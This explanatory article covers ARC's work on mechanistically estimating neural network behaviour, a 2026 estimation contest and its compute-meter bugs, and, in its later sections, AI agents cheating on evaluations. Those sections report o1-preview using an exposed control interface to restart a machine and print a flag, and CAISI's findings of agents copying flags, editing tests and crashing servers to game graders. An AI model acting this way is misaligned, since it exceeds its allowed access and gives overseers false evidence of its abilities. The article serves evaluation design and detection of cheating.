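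Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads counts as one bit. Everything in the explanation that just happened to work out counts against it in this way.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. It has two halves, which receive the same inputs and meet at a final OR gate. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and without an explanation each TRUE is a coin toss that landed heads. Noticing more of the circuit's structure gives these totals:

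| What the solver has noticed | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing the gate reduces the count for each TRUE from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415. Including the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and barely improves the total. But together with the matching ANDs and ORs, which take 7 bits, the pattern shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other, so one of the two is always TRUE and nothing remains to explain.

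ARC built the circuit by filling in one half at random and making the other its exact opposite. This construction fixed the same 23 choices that add to the explanation's total surprise, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with less surprise. ARC calls a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model.

This also determines when a list of cases counts as an explanation. For the smallest circuit of the same kind, (a AND b) OR (NOT a OR NOT b), the full explanation takes 5 bits, but there are only four cases, and checking them all takes fewer bits. Similarly, ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation of how a network recalls memorised facts, unless someone finds an explanation with less total surprise.

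### AlgZoo

ARC released AlgZoo to test whether anyone could explain even very small trained networks this well. The collection has four families of models, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. ARC has spent the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These models read one number at a time. A model with d neurons updates their values h after each number x by

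h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x),

where W_hh and W_hi are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third table turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. For a list of n numbers, the model has d + d² + nd parameters. ARC studied three sizes:

| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
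| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC found weights that solve this perfectly, with the update

h₁ ← ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)
h₂ ← ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x).

For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. For 5, 3, they hold (5, 0) and then (0, 2). So at the end, the first neuron is active if the first number is smaller, and the second neuron is active if the second number is smaller.

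The trained model works in nearly the same way. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different values of a₀ and a₁ in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, these values guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the model goes wrong when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The surprise came to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four regions that guarantee the right answer, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization that produced the model.

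Checking every region doesn't scale. In the largest of the three models, each of the 16 neurons can be on or off at each of ten steps, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, though many can't occur. For the model with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between the model's parts, and the resulting estimate roughly matched sampling.

For the model with 432 parameters, ARC had to look for meaningful neurons. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. If the list starts 3, 9, they hold about 3 and 6. Three more neurons help compute the maximum with one particular number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 makes the maximum 7, the second-largest number, while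 leaving out either of the others keeps it at 9.

ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron model that is 99 per cent accurate. But the other 11 neurons of the trained model are mostly too densely connected to read this way, and ARC couldn't turn what it knew into a good estimate of the model's accuracy. The explanation is therefore incomplete by ARC's own standard. ARC challenged readers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this model, and said it would consider success on most of the larger models a major breakthrough.

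Several readers tried to explain the model. One found that four of the neurons closely followed a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. Another found that the model became 100 per cent accurate if every number except the two largest was set to zero, which made its behaviour much easier to study. This reader described how the neurons' values move along a spiral that records the position of the second-largest number, with a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest came before or after it.

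These are real findings about the model, but they leave out what ARC wanted to know. An account based only on the two largest numbers predicts 100 per cent accuracy, but the real figure is 95.3 per cent, so the squared error is 0.047², or about 0.0022. Estimating the accuracy by sampling N runs has an expected squared error of 0.953 × 0.047/N, so about 20 runs would be about as accurate.

ARC's Hilton called one attempt a good start. He asked whether another could be turned into a way to estimate the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader answered with a method that works out which neurons are active and then combines the steps into a single matrix for each pair of positions. About six months after the post appeared, Hilton knew of no other specific efforts on these models. He described the progress in the comments as "fairly marginal"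 and said the challenge was not much closer to being solved.

### Which shortcuts remain

Guessing what the model does worked on Casper's digit network, but it earns no credit under ARC's scoring because everyone already knows what task the AlgZoo models perform. Solvers have to work out how often a particular model fails, and neither a vague account nor a plausible algorithm is enough for that.

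But a false explanation can predict a single number correctly by luck. In the hash game, someone could say that the model answers every HARD question and gets two-thirds of them right. That would earn (2 × 10 − 20)/3 = 0 points per HARD question, the same as "I don't know", so this false explanation predicts the correct average of 0.25. ARC therefore wants the error averaged over many models, made either by adding noise to the weights or, better but with more compute, by training new models from different random starts. An explanation that was right by luck for one model should then fail on others.

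The challenge also depends heavily on judging whether a method is "mechanistic". Sampling would pass a test that only required matching sampling's performance, so someone has to read each method and decide whether it deduces its answer from the weights. Requiring solvers to beat sampling wouldn't remove the need for a judge, because a program that chose its test inputs more cleverly could beat random sampling without explaining anything.

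Surprise accounting is harder to satisfy by luck because it adds bits to the score for every convenient choice, but the number of bits depends on which alternatives one thinks were possible. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit if the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, and 4 bits if it could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs. No list of alternatives is obviously correct, which makes the method hard to formalise. ARC has increasingly concentrated on squared error, partly because it is easier to work with.

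Averaging over many models allows another shortcut. A solver could train thousands of similar networks in advance, measure their accuracy, and fit a program that predicts accuracy from the weights, much as the TrojAI entrants predicted backdoors. The program would take little compute to run on a new network and might be very accurate, but it would only capture which weights go with high accuracy in the examples, not why they do. Hilton gave this as a reason why trained networks are awkward to use in a contest, and thought such predictors would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat. ARC's 2026 estimation contest used networks with random weights instead.

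## Setting the score and the budget: the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge

Random networks suit a contest better than trained ones because the organisers can generate as many as they need. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts online AI contests, offered prizes for programs that predict a random network's average output from its weights. ARC hoped for new mechanistic estimates, but in the first prize round, the best entries with published methods instead ran each network on tens of thousands of carefully chosen inputs.

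### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even when that is too rare to show up in tests. Neyman and colleagues give an example of how understanding a system's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester who only watched for catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. If the tester knew about the conditions, they could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

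Few networks will have such a convenient structure, so ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is more modest. Under this conjecture, for any kind of network and any level of accuracy, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that kind. For a network with unusual structure in its weights, the estimator would also need advice identifying that structure.

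Nobody has formally defined "mechanistic". In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its example assigns each whole number a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it gets −1. The task is to estimate the average value for all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

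Suppose someone checks m = 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 get +1 and 480 get −1, for a total of 40. The two kinds of estimate are:

- sampling: 40/m = 40/1,000 = 0.04
- mechanistic: 40/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

Sampling assumes that +1 is as common among the unchecked numbers as among the checked ones. The mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common, and that knowing the value of one number doesn't help predict the value of another. It therefore uses the thousand results only for those thousand numbers and counts the others as zero on average. It can still check numbers at random.

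The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far better here. But if two-thirds of all numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would soon reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone had checked a large share of the numbers. ARC answers that such an imbalance would have a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

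### Estimates for wide networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a mechanistic method that beats sampling on some random networks. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task is to estimate a network's average output when each input is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

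A neuron's average output is easy to calculate in the first layer. If the neuron has weights 0.3 and 0.4, its total input follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, which makes the average output 0.5/√(2π), or about 0.2. In later layers, the totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks statistics called cumulants. The first two orders are averages and covariances, and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method updates the cumulants layer by layer, up to some order K, without running the network.

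For a fixed depth and a small enough target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε² on a network n neurons wide, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this version sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to match sampling. Hilton compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to adapt the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

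Wider networks are easier to estimate because a sum of many small terms roughly follows a bell curve, but errors build up from layer to layer, so deeper networks are harder. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most c(L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of width n, where c depends only on K. With n = 256 and K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers would raise this limit 512-fold.

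### The task and the score

Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the trouble with depth as one reason for the contest. Entrants wrote a program that took a network's weights and returned the average activation of every neuron, but only the last layer counted towards the score. The warm-up networks were 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep. For the first prize round, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks with 32 layers and raised the budget from 6.8 × 10¹⁰ to 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per network.

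One run of a Phase 1 network takes about 2 × 256² × 32 = 4.2 million operations, so the budget paid for about 65,000 runs. The organisers had used about 15,000 times as many to work out the answers. They scored each network by

squared error × max(0.1, share of the budget used)

and averaged the results, with lower scores better. Using half the budget therefore halved the score for a given error, but using less than a tenth brought no further reward. An overview that AIcrowd wrote before Phase 1 had put this minimum at 0.5.

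Under this rule, the amount of computation barely affects the score for ordinary sampling. Doubling the number of runs halves the error but doubles the computation, so the score stays at about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. To do better, a sampler has to extract more information from each run or use less computation per run.

ARC allowed any method because it wanted whatever worked best, but it strongly expected the best algorithms to use no sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC still thought in July that cumulant methods would probably beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random inputs with evenly spread ones.

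ARC also set aside $10,000 of the $50,000 in Phase 1 prizes for the method that most improved its understanding. The other $40,000 depended on score alone. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) explains that ARC was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and careful performance optimisation.

### Spreading the inputs evenly

The contest's networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. An entrant can therefore average the activations over input directions only, then multiply by the average input length, about 15.98. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a set of directions that several entrants used, called a Kerdock design. It has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction, for a total of 129 × 256 × 2 =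 66,048. Directions from different groups are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. In two dimensions, the same construction gives the eight main points of the compass.

The design gives exact averages for polynomials up to degree five. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), another entrant's write-up, reports that these account for only about 36 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. That is still enough to clearly beat random inputs. The directions don't depend on the weights, so the method gets its information about a network mainly by running it.

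The leading entrants then reduced the computation needed for each run. skibidi toilet's program first ran the full network on 1,344 of the directions and identified neurons active on no more than five of them. It left these neurons out of the remaining runs, which usually cut each layer from 256 neurons to between 200 and 220, and added back an estimate of their average contribution. Removing too many neurons increases the error. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which summarises the entrants' write-ups, reports a test with 1,024 trial inputs in which a threshold of 8 activations did little harm, but a threshold of 16 roughly doubled the error.

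Faster matrix multiplication saved even more computation. Multiplying two matrices cut into quarters normally takes eight smaller multiplications, but the Strassen–Winograd method takes seven. When the method is repeated on the smaller matrices, five levels deep, it needs 7⁵ = 16,807 small multiplications instead of 8⁵ = 32,768. In skye_nygaard's test on 100 networks, the error stayed at 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ while the share of the budget used fell from 99 to 64 per cent. The score improved from 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.46 × 10⁻⁷, although the estimates were practically identical. ARC had chosen to count operations partly so that heavily optimised code would bring little advantage, but counting operations also rewards anyone who does the same calculation with fewer of them.

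These are some of the published results on the 50 public networks:

| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 |
| Kerdock design, skye_nygaard | 1.55 |
| Kerdock design with a correction from formulas, Team Puffi | 0.91 |
| Kerdock design, skibidi toilet | 0.86 |
| Formulas without sampling, Team Puffi | 16.5 |

Team Puffi's two entries make a useful comparison because the same people worked on both. Their sampling entry scored about 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ and their mechanistic one about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, which is 18 times worse and also worse than ordinary sampling. The mechanistic entry still improved on Wu and colleagues' method with K = 3, with 77 per cent lower error in a test on 30 networks. The sampling entry combined sampling with formulas for the early layers, which it used to correct the final result, reducing its error by 17.6 per cent.

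Hilton had worried that a contest on trained networks would favour programs that learn to predict a network's behaviour from many examples. The rules here allowed such programs, and one entrant, keenanpepper, trained one on about 500,000 random networks. It scored only 1.95 × 10⁻⁶. Its central component used 61 per cent of the computation, but deleting that component hardly changed the predictions.

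Some formulas also improved for reasons nobody could explain. jamesrahenry describes a threefold gain from multiplying one formula's answer by about 0.992. Different entrants found nearly the same number by trial and error, but none could derive it.

The Kerdock entries were within the rules, but they aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense because they assume that the directions they leave out behave like the ones they test. This assumption corresponds to dividing by m in the prime-factor example.

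### How well a formula could do

An entrant called trim_qewas measured how much better the formulas could get by replacing a formula method's estimates of the averages and covariances in every layer with their true values. According to jamesrahenry, this gave a score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than any in the table. A real entrant would have to estimate those values, so the score is a limit on how well methods that track only averages and covariances can do.

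When trim_qe was also given two measures of how far each neuron's distribution departs from a bell curve, its score improved to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. That was still 5.4 times worse than the top entry at the time, and jamesrahenry took it as evidence that no method of this type could reach the top of the leaderboard. The organisers later removed the two top entries, and the best remaining public score, 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, is worse than the 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ ceiling.

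The ceiling for averages and covariances also depends on the scoring rule. The formula method used about 0.6 per cent of the budget, but the rule counted this as 10 per cent. A score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ therefore corresponds to an error of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, only slightly below what ordinary sampling achieves with the full budget. With the earlier minimum of 0.5, the same estimates would have scored about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ and lost to all three Kerdock entries in the table, while with no minimum they would have scored about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and won easily.

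### Tuning to the public networks

The scores on the public leaderboard came from the same 50 networks throughout Phase 1, so entrants could tune their programs to those networks. In a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organisers said they also ran every submission on 50 private networks to check for such tuning. Prizes would depend only on a later run with newly generated networks. The participant who asked the question pointed to a submission that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers didn't comment on that submission.

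Tuning can also happen by accident. A Kerdock design works equally well, on average over new networks, in any of a large family of orientations. skibidi toilet found an orientation that seemed to improve the score on a fixed set of 50 networks by 17.7 per cent, then rejected it because chance explained the whole gain. Scores on such a set varied by about 10.6 per cent between orientations, which is enough for the best of just 13 equally good orientations to look about 17.7 per cent better than average.

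skibidi toilet's final entry scored 8.55 × 10⁻⁸ on the public networks and 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 new ones. Overfitting need not be the cause of the difference. jamesrahenry reports that the public networks were an unusually easy set, of a kind that should turn up about once in 500 draws.

### Faults in the compute meter

The budget depended on flopscope, a program that counted each entry's arithmetic. ARC warned from the start that people could hack flopscope, for example by changing the counts in memory, and said this would clearly be cheating. Several less obvious problems came up during the contest.

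One was the penalty for time spent outside the counted operations. Each second counted the same as 10¹¹ operations, more than a third of the Phase 1 budget. In one entry, such time made up 0.4 per cent of the running time but 12 per cent of the total counted against the budget. In the *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, a participant reported that the same code received a much larger penalty when resubmitted a day later, although its operation count and running time had not changed.

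An entrant called mliston found and disclosed another problem, a bug in the meter. For one operation on arrays with an unusually large number of dimensions, the meter counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly doubled the budget. mliston's best public score, 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, relied on the bug. mliston declared that score invalid and did not choose the entry for the final evaluation. Another participant had audited the standard operations and found no such undercounting, but had not tested arrays of this kind.

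The two entries that the organisers removed from the top of the leaderboard scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 900 and 60 times better than the best published entry. A bug that only doubles the budget couldn't explain those scores. According to jamesrahenry, no published technique could either, and one of the two entrants still had an ordinary entry in the middle of the leaderboard. The organisers don't appear to have published a reason for the removal, so outsiders can't tell whether the entrants broke a rule, triggered a fault by accident or did something else.

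An unusual score can come from a legitimate method rather than a fault. The entry now in first place survived the removal, but its author hasn't published the method. Its error is about a fifth of the typical Kerdock entry's. Another entrant, andrei_bulzan, had found that giving the 129 groups of directions different weights for each network could reduce the error about 5.5-fold, even on outputs not used to choose the weights. But choosing those weights required the true answers, and the best rule andrei_bulzan found without the answers removed only about 1 per cent of the error. The leading entrant may have found a much better rule, which would be a legitimate and interesting discovery.

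### Method or shape?

Phase 1 was a hard setting for mechanistic methods. Wu and colleagues had shown that their method beats sampling when a network is wide enough for its depth, but a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons may not be wide enough.

jamesrahenry looked for the point where the advantage switches, using a simple formula method and ordinary sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With 12 layers, the formulas won at every width. Sampling overtook them at fewer than 24 layers when the networks were 64 neurons wide, but only at 48 or more when they were 1,024 wide. At the Phase 1 size, the two were almost equal, with an error ratio of 1.04 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38.

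That tie applies only to a small budget. The simple formulas take about as much computation as 512 runs of a Phase 1 network, while the contest's budget allowed 65,000. With 512 runs, sampling has a squared error of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, and skibidi toilet gives 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ for a cumulant method that uses little computation. With the full budget, sampling's error falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The cumulant method can also use more computation by tracking more statistics, but even at three times the full budget its error was 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. The size of the budget therefore favoured sampling at least as much as the shape of the networks did.

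The challenge results are modest evidence that a good enough mechanistic estimator is not easy to find. ARC had been very confident that someone could significantly improve its methods, and Team Puffi did, but their new method still did worse than ordinary sampling. The results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that such an estimator exists.

The organisers responded by making the networks wider and shallower. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges that variations of sampling had tended to do best, and explains that this change would make cumulant methods more competitive. Phase 2 used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had done well. For K = 3, their conjectured limit on the error is 512 times lower than in Phase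 1.

The new budget of 2⁴¹ operations allowed 65,536 ordinary runs, almost the same number as before. But a complete Kerdock design in 1,024 dimensions has 513 × 1,024 × 2 = 1,050,624 directions, about 16 times too many. Entrants could use part of one, though in Phase 1 skye_nygaard found that using only 64 of the 129 groups gave 2.8 times the error. If a mechanistic method wins Phase 2, that result will therefore be better evidence about wide networks than about deep ones.

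AIcrowd also tightened the rules on computation. Phase 2 entries had to do all their arithmetic through flopscope and could use at most 0.4 seconds per network for anything else. Teams could make 10 submissions a day instead of 50, which left less room for tuning. The organisers planned to fix the reported billing faults and rescore the affected entries before teams chose their final submissions.

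Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The final evaluation of Phase 1 was still under way when Phase 2 began, and as of early December the organisers don't appear to have published held-out results for either phase.

### A formal test for "mechanistic"

ARC couldn't simply require mechanistic methods in the contest, because somebody would have had to judge which entries qualified. It worked for about six months on a conjecture that might have provided a formal test. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on 4 December that the conjecture had failed (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, 2026).

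The idea was to look for estimators that do slightly better than random sampling. After N runs, sampling has a squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single run. Adding this up for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. For the total to be finite, the error has to shrink a little faster than 1/N. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves this. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with a finite total without defining "mechanistic".

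ARC found such estimators for several problems, including the fraction of solutions to a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to an abstract version of the conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false. ARC checked the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean. Hilton and colleagues consider it a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording, but they see it as only a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle itself.

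Even if the conjecture had been true, the test would have allowed a shortcut. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods aren't mechanistic, but they often have a finite total too, so a search for estimators that pass the test could have returned something like the Kerdock entries. ARC still sometimes finds the test useful as a goal for AI systems, but no longer prioritizes this line of research. Hilton and colleagues now regard spending about a person-year on it as a strategic mistake, mainly because AI systems were likely to be able to solve such a formal problem soon anyway.

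## Running the problem with AI agents: flags, graders and automated research

Some entrants to the White-Box Estimation Challenge found faults in the meter that counted their computation. Organisers of security contests know this problem well, because their contestants spend the whole event looking for faults in software. AI developers now use such contests to test agents.

### What a flag proves

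In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the organisers hide a short string, the flag, in a system they have deliberately made vulnerable. It might be in a file on a web server, in an encrypted message or inside a program. The solver has to find and exploit a weakness to reach the flag, then submit it to a scoring program that checks whether it matches. Guessing is hopeless because a 30-character flag, for example, has about 2 × 10⁵⁹ possible values if each character can be any of the 95 printable characters on a keyboard.

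A correct flag shows that the solver obtained the string, but not how. At NahamCon CTF in 2020, one challenge gave contestants access to a disk that also held the flags for other challenges. According to emile.space's *complete-flag-leak*, the contestant who noticed this collected 65 flags and told the organisers. They took the challenge down within minutes and later put back a repaired version. The contestant never got credit for the leaking challenge, because nothing showed which of the 65 flags belonged to it.

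The program that checks the flag can also reveal it. In a 2018 contest, one program compared each guess with the flag character by character and printed an error message at the first mismatch. In *Code Blue CTF Quals 2018*, the competing team hxp explains how it used this message to learn whether the start of a guess was right. A solver who can test one character at a time needs at most 30 × 95 = 2,850 guesses to find a 30-character flag. The team ignored most of the program, and the program's author confirmed that this was not the intended solution.

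### Revenge challenges

Human contests usually let an unintended solution stand. rCTF's *During the CTF*, a guide from the makers of a contest platform, advises organisers not to edit a challenge once a team has solved it, since a change could affect other teams' progress. Organisers can instead release a "revenge" challenge, a second version without the flaw. At ImaginaryCTF 2023, contestants could get the flag for a web challenge called Idoriot just by requesting the file that contained it. The write-up *Idoriot Revenge* describes the second version, in which they had to log in and study the site's code.

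A revenge version can have holes of its own, as did "something revenge", the program that hxp's team solved one character at a time. A new version can also reveal the old shortcut, because anyone can compare the two and see what the organisers changed. rCTF therefore recommends encrypting the new source code with the first challenge's flag as the password, so that only teams that solved the first version can make the comparison.

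The same guide lists design faults that organisers can fix in advance. One is a challenge that a solver can bypass with about 17 million guesses (24 bits) or fewer. This rewards whoever can make the most connections to the server, so the guide suggests limiting the rate of attempts or making the secret longer.

By 2026, AI had made flags weaker evidence of a human team's skill too. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by the security company OtterSec, argues that current models can solve in a single attempt any challenge once considered medium-hard. Because a team either gets the points for a challenge or doesn't, the remaining differences between teams may come down to luck or to how much AI computation they can afford. A common proposal is to have teams compete directly against one another instead.

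### The challenge that failed to start

In September 2024, OpenAI published results from testing o1-preview and o1-mini on more than a hundred CTF challenges. With 12 attempts at each, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7 per cent of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 2.5 per cent of the professional ones.

The models did better on professional challenges than on college ones. OpenAI's explanation was that the professional set was larger and more varied, and that most of the models' solutions were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was supposed to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one also worked. The published solution guides used only the advanced technique, so the simple one was probably new to the organisers. This shortcut was also a discovery, because an attacker could use the simple technique just as well.

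In another challenge, o1-preview (in a version without its final safety training) was supposed to break into a program on a separate machine, but a bug in OpenAI's test system had prevented that machine from starting. While looking for it on the network, the model found a control interface that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake. It used this interface to find the broken machine and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the machine with an instruction to print the flag.

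The scoring program would have accepted this flag, although the model had never touched the vulnerable program. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and similar to a system administrator's ordinary troubleshooting. But it also saw elements of power seeking, since the model had responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more access and using it in an unexpected way. The flag was no evidence that the model could exploit the intended weakness, though it did suggest that the model could find a way around a broken environment. OpenAI reported that it did not see this kind of reward hacking again on its security tasks when it tested the full o1 model that December.

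### How often agents cheat

A single case doesn't show how common the problem is. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on a search of the centre's old test logs for cheating. They counted a solution as cheating if it exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how its designers had built it, and so made the measurement invalid. The model didn't have to break a stated rule or know it was doing anything wrong.

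The search covered three benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past CTF contests. In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix real bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, they have to attack a server through a particular known flaw. CAISI used its own version of CVE-Bench, with some private tasks.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
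| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Overloaded the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

The first two rows are what Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination, where a model gets information that reveals the answer. The other two are grader gaming, where the automatic scorer accepts something that isn't a solution. In one CVE-Bench task, for example, the scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o stopped it by sending an endless stream of random data, which would have worked on many servers without the flaw the task was about.

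Most of these rates are low, but a few cases can noticeably change the score on a small benchmark. If a model gets one attempt at each of Cybench's 40 challenges, a single flag copied from a website raises its score by 2.5 percentage points. CAISI found three such solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the older or weaker models it checked. It also mentions a larger effect in a test by the company Scale AI, where models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

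Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag from clues in the challenge's description, some in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Several models also edited the tests used to score their bug fixes, but the edits had no effect because the scorer restored the original tests first.

### Reading the transcripts

CAISI found these cases by having language models read the transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the centre began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. People then checked the flagged transcripts and refined the models' instructions. Several models reviewed each transcript independently, and their disagreements were often a sign that the instructions were unclear. People confirmed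 every successful case that CAISI reported.

The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook legitimate CTF solutions for cheating, because organisers hide flags in so many ways. Designers who want to check whether solvers used the intended solution should therefore write it down before the test begins, though publishing it would give agents another answer to find.

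CAISI's other recommendations deal with the environment and the rules. Designers can remove leaked answers from files, stop agents from editing anything the scorer uses, and add tests that the agent can't see. Cutting off the internet prevents agents from looking up solutions but also blocks legitimate uses such as installing software or reading documentation. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to let agents in its security tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

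CVE-Bench also has new instructions. The old prompt restricted models to the material they had received, so they weren't allowed to download the target's source code as a human researcher normally would. It also didn't require them to use the specified flaw. The new prompt allows them to inspect the source code, forbids looking up published attacks, and warns that bringing down the server by any means other than the specified flaw will count as a failure.

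### Agents that do alignment research

A CTF reviewer can compare an agent's solution with a known one, but an open research problem has no known solution. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents worked on a toy alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the toy version, a weak language model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the AI. The weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. The goal is to train the strong model to do as well as it would have if all the labels had been correct.

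Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65 per cent has a PGR of 0.25, and one that gets it to 79 per cent has a PGR of 0.95.

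The models had about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each starting from a different research direction and sharing its findings with the others. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 total hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The result is impressive, but the comparison is not quite even because the agents had many more working hours and could invent new methods.

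Many of the methods made sense. One, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model initially gives reply B an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the weak model, which is right 70 per cent of the time, chooses reply A. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for B and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A, so B still has a 63 per cent chance of being better. The method also estimates how reliable the weak model is on different kinds of example, trains the strong model on the corrected labels, and repeats the process.

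### How the agents gamed the score

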